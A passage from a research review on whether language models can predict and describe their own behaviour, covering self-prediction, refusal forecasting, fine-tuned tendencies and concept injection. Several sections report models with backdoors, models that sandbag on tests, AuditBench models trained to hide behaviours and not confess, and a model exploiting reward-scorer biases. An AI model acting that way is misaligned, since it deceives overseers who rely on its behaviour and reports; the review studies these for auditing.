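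In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered, but none of the new examples involved self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a memorised description of itself, it would have kept predicting its old behaviour. The effect was weak in GPT-3.5, and fine-tuning on more than 1,000 answers made models lose the ability to predict themselves.

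*Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines when self-descriptions follow a change in behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers to exam questions. At every training step, they controlled what share of the labels matched the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% matched, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, they fitted neither. This result is relevant to the fixed-point problem in Blandfort and Pawar's training experiment, where learning the labels changed the behaviour they described. A model trained on slightly outdated labels can still learn to describe its current behaviour, provided most of the labels are still true.

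### Where the self-advantage disappears

Nearly all of Binder and colleagues' successes involve the first word or number of a short response. When their models had to predict the length of a text, the name of a story's main character, or whether a film review would be positive, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Trained GPT-4o could not reliably predict even the third word of its output. Internal simulation would explain this pattern, because a model may be able to work out one word and its second letter within a single forward pass, but a story takes hundreds of passes, each depending on the words already written. Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to check.

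The skill also did not generalize to other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before the training and 0.48 after it.

The advantage models had in predicting themselves did not extend to sycophancy. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no better access to its own sycophancy than another model trained on the same records.

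Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, got a similar result across a much wider range of behaviour. They searched real user conversations for odd responses, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. They then trained other models to predict from their own transcripts whether a given edit would change what they did.

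Training helped a lot, and on new cases the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that read the same transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's cases, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This suggests that the self-advantage depends heavily on the task. It doesn't overturn the 17-point result, because both models are small and the task is about what caused a response rather than what the response will be.

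### Whether a model is simply most similar to itself

Llama and GPT-4o differ in training data, size and style. A model more similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o did, and the model most similar to Llama is Llama itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model's advantage in predicting itself is evidence of introspection only if it is larger than this similarity would produce.

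They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference in two ways. For the direct measure, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. For the prompted measure, they asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model can introspect, its prompted answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of a near-identical model. The 21 models included near-identical versions of OLMo-2, which differ only in the random numbers their training started from.

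The models' answers did not fit their own probabilities noticeably better than those of nearly identical models or others in the same family. The answers fitted the probabilities of unrelated models slightly worse, as similarity alone would predict. The fit was weak in every case, with no correlation above 0.25, even though the models mostly got the grammar right by both measures. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, including on nonsense text, where models have more room to differ because no answer is correct.

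Song and colleagues show that when a model predicts itself better than a dissimilar model does, this does not establish that it has special access to itself. They do not refute the measured advantage. They accept that larger closed models might behave differently, and they fine-tuned no models, whereas Binder and colleagues found little self-prediction without fine-tuning. Their questions are also about English, and a model can rightly call a sentence grammatical while assigning it a low probability, so a mismatch between the two measures is not always a failure of self-knowledge. To settle the matter, researchers could train a near-twin of Llama on Llama's behaviour and test whether it predicts Llama as well as Llama does, a comparison Binder and colleagues could not make because they had no such twin.

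The behaviour-change experiment rules out a memorised self-description, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations. If a model predicts its answers with the same weights that produce them, changing the weights changes both, so a model could pass merely because its predictions and answers share those weights.

Lindsey takes a middle position. He thinks models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because a model has access to its own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think this shows that the model is aware of its own processing. The disagreement matters less to someone who only wants good predictions, because on the short tasks Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o predicted it.

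### Predicting refusals

An overseer is more likely to want to know whether a model will refuse a request than the second letter of a word. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote or collected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels of harm. Adding two paraphrases of each gave 900 requests per model (slightly more for Llama). Each model read a request and predicted whether it would refuse, with a confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and a language model classified the response. Partial refusals counted as refusals. The models had no special training for the task.

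| Model | Accuracy (%) | d′ | Criterion | Accuracy near the boundary, leaning safe / leaning harmful (%) | Predictions at top confidence (%) | Accuracy at top confidence (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 77.8 / 78.8 | 85.4 | 98.3 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 75.0 / 75.0 | 65.2 | 96.4 | 87 |
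| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 66.0 / 69.1 | 87.0 | 89.8 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 3.29 | −0.86 | 55.6 / 66.7 | 79.1 | 76.3 | 94 |

Llama distinguished the two kinds of request about as well as Sonnet 4.5 did, but it predicted refusal far too often (hence its negative criterion), so its overall accuracy was the lowest of the four.

All four models were much worse at predicting their responses to requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because each request had three wordings and, in these boundary cases, the model refused one or two of them. A model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings can be right on at most two, or 67%. GPT-5.2's accuracy was close to this limit. The two Claude models scored higher, so some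 of their predictions must have reflected differences between the wordings, although this is based on a few dozen requests.

With three responses per request, the measured refusal rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. This weakens Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely close to evenly split between refusing and answering, which he inferred from finding almost no requests with a rate between 40% and 60%. More samples per request might reveal many in that range.

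Gondil proposes trusting the predictions that a model rates as confident and sending the others to a person. Sonnet 4.5 gave top confidence on about 769 of 900 requests and was wrong on about 13 of those. Its overall accuracy implies about 39 errors, so about 26 were among the other 131 requests. A reviewer who checked only those 131, less than 15% of the total, would see about two thirds of the errors.

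For Llama, the same policy would make things worse. Its most confident predictions were right 76.3% of the time, and its overall accuracy implies that the less confident ones were right about 94% of the time. A reviewer following the policy would check the more accurate predictions and accept the less accurate ones unchecked. GPT-5.2 falls in between, with 80% of its errors made at top confidence. An overseer would have to measure how each new model's confidence relates to its accuracy before using that confidence to decide which predictions to check.

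Routing by prediction is also useful only when there is a reason not to run the request. With a text request, it is easy to run it and see whether the model refuses. A prediction would be more useful before a long task with real consequences, but Gondil tested only single text requests.

### General knowledge of what AI systems refuse

The refusal study has no control that could separate self-knowledge from general knowledge. No model predicted another model's refusals, and Gondil never asked what a typical assistant would refuse. Anyone who has used a chatbot can guess that it will explain how vaccines work but won't help build a bomb.

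The published figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate such guessing would be. Two thirds of the requests belong to the three lowest harm levels, and a sixth belong to each of the two highest. Gondil gives refusal rates of 0.3% at the third level and 57% at the fourth. If models answer nearly everything at the two lowest levels and refuse nearly everything at the highest, someone who predicted "refuse" for the top two levels and "answer" for the rest would be right about 93% of the time, without knowing which model was involved. That equals Sonnet 4's score, exceeds those of GPT-5.2 and Llama, and is about 3 points below Sonnet 4.5's. The rule's accuracy would differ from model to model, but little of the high overall accuracy needs self-knowledge to explain it.

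A better test would use requests that models respond to differently and check whether each model predicts its own response. This test could also easily include Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with questions about AI agents in general.

The definition of refusal also affects the results. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy for the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 points, and GPT-5.2's fell to 56.8%. These models often decline part of a request and help with the rest, and a yes-or-no forecast doesn't capture that.

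A model may also find it easier to recognise a request it would refuse than to write one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether a model becomes more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one, so it needed questions that the model refuses. Asking Claude Opus 5 to write questions it would refuse produced far fewer usable ones than generating questions from a few examples and screening them by the same rule. The researchers examined 60 of Opus 5's refusals. Two coders agreed that 53 were refusals to guess, and they did not agree on any as a refusal of something wrong in itself. Opus 5 may have written few usable questions because it drew on the common picture of AI systems refusing dangerous requests, but the study does not test that explanation.

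### Explanations that help others predict a model

A model's explanation of one decision can also help predict its decisions in similar cases, even if the model makes no forecast itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. A model reads, for example, a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient who differs in at most two features, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering health, income, employment and moral dilemmas.

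Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 points possible. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each of the model's explanations with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped the predictor more.

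| Model family | Gain from own explanations (%) | Gain from another model's explanations (%) | Difference (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | +4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | +3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | +2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | +2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |

The difference is small but consistent, and it appears without any training for self-prediction. In most model families, it could come from the model's written reasoning, which the other model did not see. However, the Gemma models also show an advantage, and they do not reason in writing before they answer.

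Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, but substitute explanations from other models delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain in their results. Most of an explanation's value to the predictor therefore came from a sensible account of the case, which another model could have written. The similarity objection applies here too, because the substitutes always came from a different model family, and giving the same answer to one question doesn't make two models alike. An explanation from a more closely related model might have delivered the rest of the gain.

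Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least informative on the moral dilemmas, where an overseer might most want to know a model's real criteria. The average gain from explanations across all models was only 6.0% on these dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases.

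Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak models predict what the explaining model would do, but they misled strong models because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Acting on an anticipated answer

Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests models with a game instead of asking them about themselves. In the Second Chance Game, a model first answers a set of difficult questions. In a new conversation, it sees one of them again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without being shown the earlier answer. To do well, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid that answer.

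Models sometimes change their answers because the prompt is worded differently. To allow for this, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and the model had to choose again. For example, a hypothetical model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game gains 30 of a possible 80 points, or 37.5% of a perfect score. Many of the newer models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

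A model could also raise its score without anticipating anything, by picking at random, choosing an implausible option, or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for each strategy in twelve model entries on multiple-choice questions. Random picking would reduce accuracy to chance on questions the model had first got wrong. A model choosing implausible options would not favour its original second choice, and a noisier one would spread its probabilities more widely. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more than in the neutral version and passed all three checks on both sets of questions. A preliminary write-up of the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found that when GPT-4.1 changed its answer on factual questions, it moved to its original second choice 70.8% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance.

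These models had no training in self-prediction, so this is some of the better evidence that the ability can arise without such training, but it has two weaknesses. First, a model that could predict its answers should find the confident ones easiest to avoid, because they are the least in doubt, but Ackerman found that models changed their uncertain answers more often. Second, a model told that it had been wrong might reason that the obvious option must be deliberately misleading, so it would avoid its first choice, take its second, and pass every check. Ackerman did not test whether one model could avoid another model's earlier answers equally well, which would show whether the skill depends on self-knowledge.

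### From single responses to rates

These findings are consistent with the poor results on rates in Blandfort and Pawar's study. A model asked about one response has the exact prompt and can start working on the answer, whereas a question about a rate usually comes without any prompts to work on.

A model can also predict its individual responses more accurately than another model does and still give a worse estimate of its overall refusal rate. Sonnet 4 made 63 errors in Gondil's test. In 60 of them it predicted a refusal and then answered, and in 3 it did the opposite. Adding up its predictions would overstate its refusal rate by 57 cases in 900, or about 6 percentage points. GPT-5.2 made 100 errors, but it predicted a refusal and then answered in 45 of them and did the opposite in 55, so its predictions would understate its refusal rate by only about 1 point.

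Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Gondil's requests range from harmless to plainly criminal, and a model can score well on these by recognising the extremes. Blandfort and Pawar compare much more similar conditions, such as sycophancy in one exam subject and in another. Telling those apart is more like predicting refusals near the boundary, where accuracy was lowest.

An overseer could average single predictions into a rate, as Blandfort and Pawar did with the exact items. There is little reason to do this for short responses, because running the prompts takes about as much compute and gives the actual rate. The method would save the most compute on long responses and long tasks, but Binder and colleagues' models could not predict their own behaviour in those cases. Hedging and flattery can occur anywhere in a long reply, so a model that can predict only its first few words would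 miss much of both.

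## Describing tendencies that fine-tuning put in

When a model correctly reports an ordinary habit, it may only be repeating what people write about chatbots. To avoid this problem, researchers can fine-tune a model on examples of a behaviour that assistants don't normally have, keep any description of the behaviour out of the examples, and then ask the model in a new conversation how it behaves. They can check the answer against the behaviour they trained, and general text about AI can't supply it. The original model serves as a control because it was trained on the same general text but not on the examples.

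Fine-tuning may only partly instil a tendency, so the training data don't perfectly predict what the tuned model does. The better studies also measure the model's behaviour.

### Risky choices and insecure code

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money in which the example answer was always the riskier option. The training data never used words like "risk". When asked to describe itself, with none of its choices in view and no written reasoning, the tuned model used words like "bold", "aggressive" and "reckless". A model trained to write insecure code said that its code was insecure. Betley and colleagues call this ability behavioural self-awareness, and they also found it in models trained to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model steers a conversation until the user says a particular word.

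The models could also say how risk-seeking they were. GPT-4o rated itself as more risk-seeking after training on risky choices than after training on cautious ones. These two kinds of training push the behaviour to opposite extremes. It would be a harder test, and closer to reporting a measured rate, to see whether a model that takes the risky option 90% of the time rates itself as more risk-seeking than one that takes it 70% of the time.

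On some questions the answers were noisy and only slightly better than the baseline. Results were also weaker for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Betley and colleagues asked backdoored models whether their behaviour depended on a trigger, and compared them with models trained on the same data with the link between trigger and behaviour removed. The backdoored models were significantly more likely to answer yes in four of five settings.

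Models with backdoors could pick the right trigger from a list, but they couldn't name it when asked an open question. Betley and colleagues suspect this is due to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to go from A to B cannot go from B to A. The trigger always came before the behaviour in training, but to name it, the model has to go from the behaviour to the trigger. Adding some reversed examples to the training data allowed models to name their triggers. Many ordinary habits are conditional too, such as hedging about medicine but not about cooking, so this limit may apply to more than deliberate backdoors.

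### Whether training changed the model's character

A commenter on Betley and colleagues' post offered a simpler explanation. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people, and training on risky choices may shift the model towards characters who take risks. Such characters also describe themselves as risk-takers, so the model would describe itself accurately without examining itself. A reply objected that the game Make Me Say must be very rare in training data. The commenter answered that a character who wants somebody to say something is not unusual.

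Two studies of what fine-tuning changes inside a model bear on this. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces the effect. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that researchers train while the model's own weights stay fixed. A layer of a model multiplies its input x by a large table of weights W. The smallest kind of adapter, called rank-1, adds one term:

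h = Wx + k · b (a · x)

Here a and b are lists of numbers learned in training, and k is a constant. The product a · x is a single number that measures how strongly the input x points in the direction of a. The adapter can therefore only change the layer's output along the direction of b, by an amount that depends on the input. A steering vector is even simpler, because it adds the same list of numbers every time.

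The table shows the share of answers that matched the planted tendency. For the rank-1 adapter, Bozoukov and colleagues report the result from the best single layer in each test.

| Planted tendency | Rank-32 adapter on all layers | Rank-1 adapter on one layer | Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
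| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Adding one vector at one layer is thus nearly enough to produce the whole effect. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already found this for risky choices in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In a Gemma model trained to choose safely, the vector raised the probability of "cautious" and of words for "reduce" in several languages. The researchers suggest that the original model already has a general representation of caution, which it uses for many tasks, and that fine-tuning simply strengthens it.

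On this account, the same push makes the model choose safe bets and call itself cautious. The self-report is true, but the model didn't base it on those choices. Some test questions are also easy to answer correctly this way. For example, a vector that made the word "insecure" more likely everywhere would produce the right answer to "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

Lindsey reads the steering-vector result differently, as a sign that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism, since a model can describe a tendency that exists only as a change to its internal activity. A single vector is unlikely to also encode a separate sentence such as "I take risks", which supports his reading over the view that training taught the self-description separately from the tendency. But a change of character would also need only one vector, so the result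 is consistent with both his reading and the commenter's.

Bozoukov and colleagues also compared the vectors for risk and for insecure code, and found them almost unrelated. Applying the risk vector to the code questions gave scores of only about 0.2, and applying the code vector to the risk questions gave about 0.1. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts instead of developing one general self-awareness. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because there is no reason to expect a vector that makes a model take risks to also make it write insecure code, so the model would have no insecure coding to report.

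A generic-subject control, which asks the model about others as well as itself, would be more informative. If a model steered towards risk also described its friends and other assistants as reckless, the vector would be affecting its descriptions generally, not only those of itself. One experiment by Betley and colleagues comes close to this. They trained a model to have one attitude to risk as itself and different attitudes when it played characters such as "my friend Lucy" or a family doctor. The model described each attitude correctly, including for characters that were not in the training. So a model can distinguish its own tendency from other people's, at least when its training contained the contrast.

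### When behaviour and self-description come apart

If training changes a model's general character, a later round of training might repair its self-descriptions more thoroughly than its behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) ran an experiment that can be used to check this, described in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. The team then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' responses to provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves on scales such as good to evil.

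Across the 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' measured harmfulness rose from near zero to 0.71, and they rated themselves at 0.62. After the corrective training, their self-rating fell to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The largest model's measured harmfulness fell to 0.18, so the two smaller models account for most of the gap between self-rated and measured harmfulness.

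The scoring may explain part of this gap. Vaugrante and colleagues took ten responses to each prompt and counted only the most harmful one, so a model that was usually harmless could still get a high score. Even so, a developer who had asked the two smaller models whether the repair had worked would have been misled. The high correlation hides this error because it comes largely from the contrast between models in very different states.

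### Reporting numerical weights

A change of character can't explain the results of Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, because the tendencies they planted were random numbers. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of purchase to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each chooser had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. Given two options, the chooser took the one with the higher score:

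Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, rescaled to a common range, and w₁ to w₅ are the chooser's weights. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training data never included the weights. The models also couldn't guess them from common sense, since Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

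They then had the tuned models make new choices and estimated the models' weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. In a second round of training, they gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested their reports on the other half.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights the tuned model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
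| Weights the original model reported and weights the tuned model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights the tuned model reported and weights it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reported and used weights for purchases with no planted preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The third row is the closest any of this research comes to a model reporting a statistic about itself without training in how to report. A correlation of 0.54 is far from precise, since the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Estimating five weights from 50 choices per character adds noise, which lowers the correlation somewhat. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of from similar tests in people is about 0.8, and the models approached that after training on reports.

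The rate at which a model chooses the condo with the higher ceilings, however, depends on which condos it sees as well as on its weights. This difference may help explain why models report weights better than rates. A model has to apply its weights every time it compares two condos, but if Blandfort and Pawar are right, no single pass through the model contains a rate.

The last two rows need more caution than the rows on planted weights. Without planted preferences, a model playing a new character chooses roughly as it thinks people choose. So a sensible guess about what people want from a breakfast cereal would match the model's choices fairly well, and another model could make the same guess. The experiment compares each model only with itself before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement is specific to that model.

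### Looking inward or reading a stored description

Plunkett and his co-authors don't claim to have shown introspection. In a later post about the work, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) set out two explanations for the model's accurate reports. In the first, the model picks up the weights from its decision process as that process runs. In the second, which they call cached self-knowledge, fine-tuning changes how the model chooses and also stores a description along the lines of "I care most about floor area", which the model later recites. In that case, the report is accurate because the same training produced both the choices and the description, not because one caused the other.

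The difference between these explanations matters to an overseer. Later training could change the model's choices without updating a stored description of them, whereas a report that came from the decision process would change along with that process.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, which shares an author with the original study, repeats the experiment on open models and tests them at different points in training. The largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the intended weights long before it could describe its choices accurately. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a report. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never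 learned to report the intended weights. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, reports correlated negatively with choices.

A model can therefore have a strong, stable tendency that it describes badly, and more of the same training can change that. Where the preferences sit in the model may help explain this. Removing parts of the adapter layer by layer showed that the accurate model used preference information five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. When the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much better. They suspect that, for a model to report its preferences accurately, the preferences must be in place before the layers that put things into words.

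They also tested whether choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of the model. In 32 pairs of models, they scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to each task, then compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. This suggests that the choices and the reports have a shared cause, rather than the reports coming from a separately stored description, though only for this one kind of decision.

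### Training one adapter to make many models report

Models don't describe themselves reliably without training, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to teach them to do so in a way that carries over to new models. Their questions are about general tendencies, whereas other researchers train models to admit faults after a task. The method has five steps.

1. Fine-tune many copies of one starting model, mostly Llama-3.3-70B, each on a different known behaviour. The full collection has 682 copies in eight categories. One copy mentions tidal pools whatever the topic, and another introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling.
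2. Attach one shared adapter to a few of these copies and ask each a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics.
3. Adjust the shared adapter, and nothing else, so that each copy becomes more likely to give the correct description of its own behaviour. Repeat with other copies.
4. Use the adapter on copies held back from the earlier steps, have another model grade the reports from 1 to 10, and train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to false ones.
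5. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same starting model and ask it about its behaviour.

A single adapter has to make each of hundreds of copies produce a different answer, so it can't memorise one description. The copies differ only in their fine-tuning.

Qwen3 models correctly described new behaviours from the same categories 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new behaviours also rose with variety in training, from 20.5% with one category of behaviour to 64.4% with seven.

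Results were lower on models from earlier auditing research, which differed from the training copies in their behaviours and in how they were made. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as covertly promoting a country's interests, and were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour within ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model trained to exploit 52 known biases in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model revealed 16 of these biases, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the aim that connected them, which was to get high scores.

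### False reports

The adapter produces many false reports. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging), and 33.0% of the reports mentioned sandbagging or something similar. So did 15.8% of the reports from models with other hidden behaviours. If one model in ten sandbags and these rates hold generally, a single report of sandbagging would raise the probability that a model sandbags from 10% to only about 19%. Many of the false reports describe behaviours from the adapter's own training set, especially when researchers attach it to the starting model with no planted behaviour.

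*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) independently tested the adapters on seven planted behaviours in Qwen3-14B and found them even less consistent. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of the models' reports described a wrong behaviour rather than stating that there was nothing to report, so a consistent answer did not indicate a correct one.

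Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. However, an auditor needs the fine-tuning data to use it, and could learn a good deal by reading that data. The method is most useful when a model has generalised beyond its data, for example from giving wrong trivia answers to being broadly harmful.

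Shenoy and colleagues' scoring also limits what the success rates show about self-knowledge. Their grader accepts "I have issues with response length" as a correct description of a model that writes very long answers, so a report can pass without giving the direction or rate of the habit. The correct answers used in training also describe the data each copy was trained on, which may not match its behaviour. In one category, the behaviour appeared in only 6 to 15% of the training examples, and some of the resulting models never showed it when tested. Shenoy and colleagues kept these models in after finding that removing them made little difference. Training on such answers suits an auditor who wants to know what data a model was trained on, but it teaches some models to report habits they don't have.

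### Mild habits of ordinary models

Most of the planted tendencies are strong and uniform, and the model learned them last. The habits people usually ask about, such as hedging, appear in some answers and not others, vary in degree with the topic, and come from many stages of training.

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether it matters when the model acquired the behaviour. They added each of two AuditBench behaviours either before or after training the adapter. If they added it before, the behaviour was already part of the starting model. Models correctly described the behaviours added later in 22 and 26% of reports, but those added earlier in only 8 and 10%. Without the adapter the figure was zero, so the adapter does help somewhat with older behaviours. But it learns by comparing copies that differ from a common starting model, and an ordinary habit is already part of that model.

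How accurately a model describes a behaviour also depends on how it acquired that behaviour. *WaXup* (2026) extends the adapter method by averaging the weights of existing fine-tuned models to create more training cases. It reports that the extended method generalises better to new behaviours but still has difficulty with those learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its responses. Developers use reinforcement learning to shape much of how an assistant talks to people, so this limitation affects many of an assistant's habits.

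The adapter's expectations also affect its reports. When Shenoy and colleagues added harmless role-playing models to its training, its average rate of correctly describing the hidden behaviours in AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. General expectations about assistants similarly affect ordinary self-reports.

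Plunkett and colleagues found that training models to report planted preferences also improved their reports of preferences that had not been planted. This is the best evidence that training on planted tendencies can help with ordinary ones, but the study did not control for common sense. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the gains were narrow.

Researchers could test more directly whether these findings extend to ordinary habits by training mild habits into a model. They could train copies of the model to hedge on 10, 30 or 50% of legal questions, measure how often each copy hedges, and ask each copy to estimate its own rate. If the estimates rose with the measured rates, while the copies' answers about AI assistants in general stayed the same, the copies would be reporting a habit of ordinary strength that they could not have inferred from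 general knowledge.

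## Whether reports draw on the model's internal states

A model that describes itself based on its training text is right only where that text happens to be true of it. A report caused by the internal state it describes could stay accurate even where the text doesn't describe the model correctly, for instance after further training or where the model differs from other assistants. To look for such reports, researchers change something inside a model without changing its input text, then check whether its answers change.

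### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, developed the best-known test of this kind in 2025 and called it concept injection. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every word or word-piece. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations in a different conversation:

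h ← h + α · v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the pattern for bread, and α sets the strength of v. The same kind of steering vector can make a model take risks, but in this case the model has to detect the vector.

Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. A response counts as a hit if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model notices the injection only from what it has already written.

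In a test with 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 20% at the best layer and injection strength. The released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain its correct detections. Some misses were odd, such as when "ocean" was injected and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

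In a second experiment, Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. If he injected the pattern for bread into the activations before the forced word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having said it. Injecting the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations as well as on the transcript, so a researcher can make it misreport what it intended by changing those activations.

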